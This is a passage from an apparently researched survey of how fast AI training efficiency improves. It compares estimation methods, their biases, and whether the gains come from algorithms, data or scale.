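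The fitted values were α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. Effective parameters therefore grew at a rate of 0.06 per year, and effective data at 0.90. These rates sum to 0.96, which gives a doubling time for effective compute of ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues used resampled fits instead of these rounded values and got a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

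Taken at face value, these coefficients mean that nearly all the progress came from using data better, but the evidence for that split is poor. When one yearly coefficient was higher in the resampled fits, the other was lower, so neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, though their combined effect was fairly stable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure could make parameters the main source instead. The formula also cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

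#### Choosing among ninety formulas

The formula above is one of about 90 that Ho and colleagues tried. Some gave each test its own rate of progress, some allowed improvement only in parameters or only in data, and some let the exponents α and β change over time. To choose among them, they used leave-one-out cross-validation, which meant removing one language model from the dataset, fitting each formula to the rest, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. A formula that only fits quirks of the data predicts the missing losses poorly.

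The preferred version gave each test its own constants A and B but kept the exponents and yearly coefficients the same for all three. It explained about 91% of the variation in losses not used to fit it. One alternative predicted slightly better but had two more coefficients and gave no single rate of progress. Pooling the ten best formulas produced a median of 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

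The formulas with changing exponents did almost as well as the preferred one, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation. On a graph of loss against compute, a changing exponent means that better software tilts the line instead of only shifting it. These data can't rule that out, and if the lines tilt, the halving time of 8.4 months is only an average over the model sizes in the sample. Most of those models were small. About 80% of the ones with known compute used between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 50,000 times more than the top of that range.

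Ho and colleagues also applied the fixed-performance method to the same records. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a language model from 2019, halved every 14.9 months. The halving time was 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher, a larger model from 2021. These estimates differ by up to a factor of 2.5 only because of the choice of target and the small number of models near each one, so Ho and colleagues relied on the statistical fit.

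Some of the measured progress may come from changes in testing. Newer models process more text at once, which makes the next token easier to predict. By a rough calculation, this could reduce loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as all software progress does. Whether longer inputs count as a confounder or a software improvement depends partly on definitions, since several algorithmic advances were designed to make them possible. Differences in how models split text into tokens mattered less. A formula that allowed for them gave an estimate of 8.0 months.

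#### How much came from scale?

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate of software progress over 2014 to 2023 and estimated that better pre-training software was worth about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute contributed 6 orders of magnitude and software 4.3, so software accounted for 42% of the growth measured in orders of magnitude.

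Ho and colleagues are wary of the 22,000-fold figure. No two models in their data show a gain of even 10,000. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. Over nine years, the gain is about 190 if the compute needed halves every 14.3 months, but 17 million if it halves every 4.5 months. Some improvements also save more compute at one scale than at another. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Ho and colleagues estimate that correcting the balance saves a factor of 1.75 in compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for one the size of Google's PaLM. Epoch AI equates this discovery with 8 to 16 months of average progress.

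The Shapley method gives software a smaller share, 5% to 40%, with scale taking the other 60% to 95%. These are shares of the improvement in prediction between particular pairs of models, so they needn't match a count of OOMs. Software accounts for about a quarter of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-2 in 2019, but only 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, because developers increased the size of their models and datasets so much in so short a time. Software progress itself showed no sign of slowing. Ho and colleagues compared its rate before and after various years and usually found it slightly faster in the later period, though the difference was pronounced only when they split the data at the start of 2017.

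The transformer was the largest single advance that "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" could isolate. The paper estimates that it helped as much as multiplying compute by 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

### Revisions and an objection

Ho and colleagues revised their estimates for the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Their preferred formula gave 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the different formulas gave 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract kept the main estimate of about 8 months but widened the range to between 2 and 22.

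| Estimate | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, fixed at AlexNet's level | 16 | 1.7× | 0.23 |
| Images, statistical fit | 9 (3.6 to 25) | 2.5× (1.4× to 10×) | 0.40 |
| Language, statistical fit, first version | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 0.43 |
| Language, statistical fit, conference version | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) | 0.59 |

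Parker Whitfill, who has also worked on such estimates, later found a bug in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, fixing it changed the numbers very little. Epoch AI now quotes a central estimate of 3× a year for the study, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×. This interval is much wider than the original because it is based on updated data. At 64× a year, the compute requirement would halve every two months, and Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about the fast end of their range. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly have higher central values, with intervals at least as wide.

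A deeper problem is that the formula uses the year as a stand-in for software, so it assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the quality of software differs between developers, and that it may influence how much compute they choose to use.

Suppose the developers with the best software also carry out the largest training runs. Their models do well for both reasons, but of these two factors the formula includes only compute, so it overestimates the coefficient on compute. The doubling time is proportional to that coefficient, so it is also too long, and software progress looks slower than it is. If developers with better software tend to use less compute because they need less, progress looks faster than it is. Adding more models of the same kind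 wouldn't remove the bias.

Ho writes that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower than his paper's estimate, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Researchers can avoid this problem by training the old and new models themselves, as Hernandez and Brown did, because they then decide how much compute each model gets. But this is affordable only for small models. GPT-3's training run used about a million times as much compute as AlexNet's, and the largest runs since then have used more than a thousand times as much as GPT-3's.

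## Why do recent estimates of software progress differ so much?

Recent estimates of software progress range from 3× to 60× a year (0.5 to 1.8 OOMs), according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of 2× to 6×, but that range comes from a 2024 study. The estimates differ partly because data is thin and partly because researchers use the same name for several different quantities.

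### One scale from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models approach full marks. Ho and colleagues got around this in their *Rosetta Stone* paper by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. They could then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025 even if nobody had run the two on the same test. Their formula is:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

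C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. As in the vision study, σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 2, a model one unit above that level scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores best match the 1,324 actual ones. This works only if the models' tests overlap. If one model has scores on tests A and B, and another has scores on B and C, then B connects the two models. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

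The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

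The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so a later comparison of capability with compute isn't circular. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and when Ho and colleagues repeated the fit with random sets of benchmarks removed, the rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the published ECI has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

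A single number loses some information. Claude models score higher on a software engineering benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and lower on one that uses images. But the predictions are fairly good for most benchmarks with plenty of data.

### Different answers from the same data

To get from this scale to a rate of software progress, a researcher has to remove the part of the improvement that came from extra compute. If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the calculation is:

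ln(software factor) = capability gain per year / k − ln(compute factor)

Both factors are yearly, and k is again the return to compute. The formula divides by k and then takes an exponential, so a modest error in k causes a large error in the result.

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues used the average k of the three LLaMA families, 0.168. After they subtracted the effect of compute, the best models still improved by 0.297 units a year, which gives a software factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Using k from a single family instead gives 5× for the first LLaMA family, 4× for LLaMA 2, and 20× for LLaMA 3.1. They distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out.

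They also regressed capability on compute and release date across all the models, which gave an estimate of 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. But compute and release date rise together, so the data give little basis for separating their effects. The regression implies a k of about 0.12, well below the family average.

Another of their variants ignores dates when estimating k and fits one line through all the models. That line is too steep because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better software, so its slope includes the effects of both. This variant gives a k of 0.22 and software progress of only 2.7× a year. The same team can therefore get estimates from 2.7× to 20× from the same dataset, depending on how it separates the effect of compute from that of time.

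The choice of models also affects the estimate. Ho and colleagues got the 6× figure by following the most capable models at each date. When they instead followed the models with the best software for their compute, they got 9×.

### Following the cheapest model

A more direct method, which doesn't require an estimate of k, is to pick a level of capability, find the first model to reach it, and then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models' training compute, plotted against release date, is the rate of progress.

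Ho and colleagues used this method as a check. They divided their scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide, and ten of the bands had enough models to fit a line. The results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, made it his main method in December 2025. He objected that the supposedly better estimate uses even less data, from twelve LLaMA models. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. The mean across capability levels, weighted by his judgement of where the data were best, was almost 60× a year, and the median was 16×. Epoch AI records his overall guess as 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

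The mean is so much higher than the median largely because of one capability level, where the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. The first model to reach that level was xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with far less compute. Anthropic already had more efficient software than xAI, and the method counted this difference between the companies as progress over time. The median is safer to quote because it stayed at 16× when Scher removed Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, while the weighted mean fell to 44×.

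### Software progress in METR's time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the subtraction method to a different measure of capability, METR's time horizon. It estimates the effect of compute from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, ten times the compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold.

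METR's long-run trend was a doubling of time horizons every seven months, or 3.3× a year. Based on the relationship between time horizon and effective compute in the two families, growth that fast needs effective compute to rise about 14× a year. Training compute grew about 4× a year, which leaves roughly 3.5× a year for software, with a 95% interval of 2× to 37×.

This estimate uses a measure closer to real work than a multiple-choice test, and it captures some of the gains from post-training. But it depends on only two families of models. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR normally would. The lines also flatten somewhat at the top. If compute helps less at larger scales, software must have contributed more than 3.5×.

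Estimates also depend heavily on the period they cover. METR's data suggest that the time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. Using that figure in the same calculation, with compute still growing 4× a year, gives software progress of about 24× a year. The calculation is rough, but it shows that estimates of 3.5× and 20× don't necessarily conflict, because they may describe the years before and after developers began training models to reason.

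### The price of using AI

Some striking figures about AI efficiency measure the price of using a model, not the compute needed to train it. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. He found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023.

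The best-known example is more extreme than the average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, so the price fell about 80-fold a year.

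Prices fall for several reasons unrelated to better training software. Chips get cheaper, and competition forces companies to accept lower margins. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than is efficient for training alone, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that one to two OOMs of extra training compute can save about one OOM of the compute needed to run the model. A company that makes this trade lowers its prices while its training becomes less efficient.

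Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the software part. They multiplied the price of each token by the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark, because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use many tokens. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the price of a given level of performance fell 5× to 10× a year. They then looked only at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Dividing by the improvement in hardware left about 3× a year.

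How fast prices fell depended heavily on performance. They fell 31× a year for the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7× a year for the lowest-scoring group. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the better models may have made more use of distillation or designs that activate only part of the network for each token.

Roodman's 13× estimate includes the factors that Gundlach and colleagues removed. Dividing it by Epoch AI's estimate of yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, 1.49×, would lower it to about 9×. That figure would still include the effects of competition and of training small models for longer.

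*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues' 3×. Epoch AI's figure describes the compute needed to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running one. Training compute and running costs could easily have changed at different speeds, so the agreement between these two estimates is weak evidence that either is right.

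### Missing compute figures and too few models

The leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers either leave their models out or guess the figures. Leaving them out can distort trend lines drawn through the models that reached a given capability level with the least compute. For example, OpenAI's o1 may well have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no reliable compute figure for it. If so, including o1 would have made the line start lower and fall less steeply.

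Bad compute estimates distort this method's results even more, because it selects the model with the lowest compute at each level. If someone underestimates a model's compute by a factor of ten, that model will probably become a point on the line, whereas a model whose compute is overestimated will usually be left out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because the data contained wrong compute figures for a couple of small models.

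The shortage of models produces even stranger results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million×, in a year. Ho and colleagues give this example as a warning about their own direct method. The two models came from different companies, and most of the gap between the companies' software surely existed before either model came out.

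### Differences between developers

Whitfill, who argued that differences between developers could bias the 2024 study of language models, also roughly calculated how large that bias might be. In controlled experiments, where the software stays fixed, the part of a model's loss that depends on data falls with an exponent of about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by this exponent, so using 0.37 would make the estimated rate about nine times lower.

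This correction divides the logarithm of the annual growth factor by nine, which would reduce software progress from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×, close to no progress. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in its data.

The bias could also run the other way. In simulations where true progress was 45% a year, Whitfill found that the estimate fell to 16.5% when better software was moderately correlated with larger datasets, and rose to 93% when better software was correlated with smaller ones.

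Estimates that use a single family of models to measure the effect of compute largely avoid this problem, because models in a family share the same software. Two such estimates are 6× and 3.5× a year. Their intervals are wide, but the estimates give some reason to doubt that the true rate is as low as 1.1×.

Developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer. The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as the typical small developer. Even within a company, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of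 efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

Gaps this large can exceed several years of progress at 3× a year, so comparing two individual models is a nearly useless way to measure the trend. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. That is about 3.5× a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. On a mathematics test, the shared gain was 11-fold, or a little over 4× a year.

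### Training for the test, and training that nobody counts

Developers might also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks without making them better at much else. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies publish scores with benchmarks on which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, which is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress and small enough to be due to chance.

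If a gap of this size was real and built up over two years, it inflated the yearly software gain by 0.06 units, and removing it would lower the main estimate from 6× to about 4×. So the effect could matter, but progress would still be rapid. The test could miss cases where a company trains for a whole type of question, because that would raise scores on both sets of benchmarks.

Post-training makes some estimates of software progress too low and others too high. The 2024 study measured only how well models predict text, so it missed most of the gains from training models to follow instructions and reason. Newer studies use benchmarks that reflect those gains, but they usually count only pre-training compute, so they attribute gains from post-training compute to better software. The missing compute is probably small for most models in these datasets, but it is not small for Grok 4, which used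 a lot of post-training.

Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart and found that the newer one performed better with about an eleventh of the training compute, but produced about seven times as many tokens on the test. So some of the compute that reasoning models appear to save in training is instead used to run them.

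### Catching up and moving ahead

Suppose one company reaches a new level of capability with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later another company reaches the same level with 10^25. The compute needed to catch up has fallen tenfold. Effective compute is supposed to measure progress at the frontier, which here means how much compute the old software would have needed to match a model trained now with 10^26 FLOP. The tenfold gain in catching up doesn't imply that this amount is 10^27 FLOP.

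Catching up is easier in several ways. The follower knows that the goal is reachable and may know roughly how the leader got there. It can also train on the output of existing models, which is impossible for a capability that no model has yet. But progress at the frontier is much harder to measure, because it depends on how well an old recipe would have done with far more compute, and usually nobody has tried that.

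Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence that the two can diverge. Among major developers, the training compute needed for a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or roughly 6× a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or more than 50× a year. Yet at the frontier, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

That share probably overstates the role of compute. In their data, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while the industry trend of 5× a year would give less than a 60-fold increase, so the result depends heavily on which models come first and last in the sample. The sample also ends in March 2025, only about six months after the first reasoning models came out. Still, the general pattern is believable, because companies far behind the leader can improve their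 efficiency very quickly by adopting what already works.

The table sorts the estimates by what they follow.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Models in METR's trend | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | All models with compute figures | 20× | 7× to 40× |
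| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | Catching up with a fixed level | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, median | Catching up with a fixed level | 16× | 2× to 30,000× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of use, adjusted | about 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| Roodman | Price of use, unadjusted | 13× | not given |

Catching up is the right measure for a government that wants to know how soon smaller groups will be able to reach a dangerous capability, and a rate of 10× to 20× a year is plausible. Those figures are probably too high for forecasting how far the leading company could get with better software alone. The estimates closer to the frontier have central values of 3.5× and 6×, though they draw partly on data from before reasoning models.

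Nearly all these figures also assume that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), testing this assumption requires efficiency measurements at several scales.

### Ho's best guess

In a February 2026 survey of the evidence for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. In late November, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed no newer estimate of the yearly rate.

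Ho doesn't derive his 10× estimate from a formula, and he says it might change from day to day. He considers the evidence shoddy, but he doubts it is a coincidence that different methods all find efficiency improving several-fold a year. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods use many of the same models and compute figures. His reason for going above 3× is stronger. The older estimates leave out most of post-training, where developers have made some of their largest recent gains.

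He also gives a simple check that needs only a few models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. He uses other GPT models without reasoning to estimate how much extra pre-training compute that improvement would normally take. This gives software progress of 2× to 5× a year, or about 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years.

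The comparison holds compute fixed, so it avoids the worst problem with the statistical estimates. But it covers only one pair of models and one test, and gpt-oss-20b may have learned from the output of larger models whose compute wasn't counted. The result is also lower than Ho's best guess. A recent speed-up in progress, which Ho thinks is possible, could explain this, because most of the five years came before reasoning models.

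If training compute stayed constant, six OOMs of software progress would take 20 years at 2× a year, the bottom of his interval, and three and a half years at 50× a year, the top.

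## Do the gains come from new algorithms, better data or larger scale?

Estimates of what software could achieve on a fixed stock of chips usually assume that software would keep improving at its past rate. That is reasonable if past gains came from ideas that work equally well in small and large training runs. But if much of the gain appeared only because developers kept enlarging their runs, that part would stop growing when the runs did. Effective compute would then no longer be a single number, because the same software could multiply compute by 50 in one run and by 5,000 in another.

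Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At his best guess of 10× a year, software should have become about a million times as efficient in between. Yet both models are transformers, and the differences between their designs don't look big enough to explain a factor of a million. Ho thinks better data and larger scale both account for a good part of the gain.

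### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain reported in the 2024 study of language models. They ran ablation experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one feature at a time for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

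Most features made little difference. A newer activation function, the rule that turns each artificial neuron's input into its output, gave a gain of 1.17×. A better way of representing word order gave a gain of 1.44×, and schedules for adjusting the learning rate differed by less than 5%. The largest gains, a little under 2× each, came from a better optimizer (the procedure that corrects the parameters) and from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range.

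These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four old features at once, the separate results implied that it would need 3.4 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Multiplying the gains claimed in individual papers therefore overestimates software progress. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a technique report larger gains for it than later comparisons do, which makes the overestimate worse.

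They also compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern transformer. For improvements they couldn't easily test, they used figures from other papers: 3× for better datasets, 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of the network's parts. That brought the total to about 60×, which is still more than 350 times too small.

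### Curves with different slopes

The missing factor appeared in experiments that trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, using between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3× at about 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3×10^16 FLOP, because its loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows.

Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as A × C^(−a) with the old recipe and as B × C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute. A new-recipe run with compute C matches an old-recipe run with compute F* when

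A × F*^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

Solving for F* and dividing by C gives the compute-efficiency gain:

gain = F*/C = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the slopes a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, as the simple definition of effective compute requires. If b is larger than a, the gain grows as a power of compute.

We can estimate that power from the two measurements. The gain rose by a factor of 26/6.3, or 4.1, while compute rose 30-fold, so the exponent is log 4.1 / log 30, or about 0.42. From 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP, compute grows by a factor of 10^8, and the gain becomes 6.3 × (10^8)^0.42, or roughly 14,000×. A 2026 revision of the paper gives fitted slopes of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, which make the exponent 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. With the revised small-scale gain of 7.9×, the estimate at 10^23 FLOP is about 10,000×.

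Gundlach and colleagues' own total is 21,400× at the scale they take as the 2025 frontier, including the 2× for mixture-of-experts. In the first version of the paper, they broke the gains down as follows:

| Source of the gain | At the 2023 frontier (1.3×10^22 FLOP) | At the 2025 frontier (2×10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 725× | 846× |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
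| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

The Chinchilla rebalancing, named after a DeepMind model, corrected the scaling rule in 2022 so that model size and data grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its benefit mathematically and did not test it by experiment. The old and new rules give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP, but above that the old rule becomes increasingly less efficient than the new one. Together, the rebalancing and the switch to transformers account for 91% of the 2025 gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

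A gain of this kind can grow every year without any new ideas. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and kept their software unchanged since then, while their training compute grew 4.2× a year. The gain over the LSTM would have grown by a factor of 4.2^0.42, or about 1.8×, every year. Gundlach and colleagues put the figure at 1.63×. An analyst would find steady software progress when comparing each year's models with an LSTM, but none when comparing them with a 2017 transformer.

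An exponent of 0.42 means that each OOM of actual compute adds 1.42 OOMs of effective compute on the LSTM's scale. A forecaster who attributes the extra 0.42 to research will wrongly expect it to continue after compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the 155× gain would still have come from the single switch to transformers.

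### Weaknesses of the extrapolation

The LSTM runs ended below 10^17 FLOP, so a gain at 10^23 is an extrapolation across six orders of magnitude. The first version of the paper fitted its slopes only to results above 10^16 FLOP, which leaves less than one order of magnitude of LSTM data for fitting the line. Small errors in the slope become large errors in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues used a trend through notable models of all kinds, so their 10^23 FLOP is far below the real frontier. The line I derived from two points would give a gain of almost half a million at Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP.

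The LSTMs may also have done badly because nobody knows how to train them well at larger sizes. Researchers spent years working out the best settings for transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. Earlier studies of other tasks have produced conflicting results on whether architecture affects the slope.

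The close match with the 2024 study is less impressive than it looks. The first version's total for 2012 to 2023, 6,930×, fell short of 22,000× by a factor of 3.2, a gap that Gundlach and colleagues suggested could come from better data or many small innovations. The revision lowered the total to 3,360×, which widened the gap to 6.5×. They ran no experiments on data, and took their allowance of 3× for better data from a comparison of common web datasets that reports 10× for the best one. They also left out post-training.

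Ho raises a different problem, which is that AI systems have recently become much more capable without much growth in training compute. With an exponent of 0.42, using three times GPT-4's training compute, which is more than most leading models had used by late 2025, multiplies a scale-dependent gain by only 1.6. So scale dependence may explain much of the measured progress up to 2023, but it explains little of the progress since then.

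### Which innovations need scale?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) classes an innovation as compute-independent if it gives similar gains in small and large training runs, and as compute-dependent if it helps a lot in large runs but does little, or even hurts, in small ones. The paper classes the transformer and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent, and layer normalisation and rotary embeddings (a way of representing word order) as compute-independent.

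They estimated the transformer's gain from the translation results in the paper that introduced it. For English to German, a basic transformer did slightly better than a combined group of older models and took 3.3×10^18 FLOP to train instead of 7.7×10^19, a saving of more than 20×. For English to French, a larger transformer did about as well as a similar group trained with 50 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues' line gives a larger gain, 91×, for the biggest runs of 2017.

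Sanderson and colleagues then tested several innovations by training small GPT-style models at two sizes. The compute-independent ones together gave a gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. That trend fits the theory, but the experiments did not reach a scale where the predicted benefits appeared. They also classified some innovations by argument alone. For example, they counted sparse attention, which lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent mainly because it is most useful for very long texts.

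Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the role of scale because they treated the advantage of mixture-of-experts as a constant 2×. Forethought cites two later studies in which the advantage grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One found 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

Reasoning training probably needs scale too. It works by rewarding a model's successful attempts, so a model too weak to succeed even occasionally has nothing to learn from. Forethought considers this suggestive but finds no study that measures how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute.

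### The case for data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that came from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training included large amounts of synthetic data (text written by other models) covering mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

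Developers also spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each. Some of the money pays experts to write questions and worked answers. Developers also buy training environments, such as working copies of shopping websites, where a model can practise tasks. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending shows that developers think data is valuable, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge accepts that they spend much more on compute.

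Millidge offers no measurements, but he proposes an experiment that trains old and new recipes on old and new data with compute held fixed. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one dataset isn't a fair test of models trained on another.

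At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved efficiency 12×, and six years of better recipes improved it 3.7×. In orders of magnitude, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. But changing both together improved efficiency only about 15× (1.57× a year), not the 44× you get by multiplying the separate gains. Separate gains also overstated the combined gain in the ablation experiments.

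The balance could be different in large runs. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. Many improvements to recipes also keep very large runs stable, which doesn't help small runs. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written examples, which are central to Millidge's argument. Nearly all the datasets were different selections from the same collection of web pages, so the gains came from research into choosing text, not from buying more of it.

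Hans Gundlach, the lead researcher on the *Origin* paper, is sceptical that data matters most. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), he examines modern attempts to reproduce GPT-2. Developers can now match the smallest GPT-2 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the tokens, and the largest with about a third. However, OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times in 2019, which is an inefficient use of compute. Gundlach guesses that better text gave a 2× to 4× gain for a dataset of fixed size, and that the rest came from using data more sensibly. He finds better data a more convincing explanation for gains on specialised benchmarks such as advanced mathematics.

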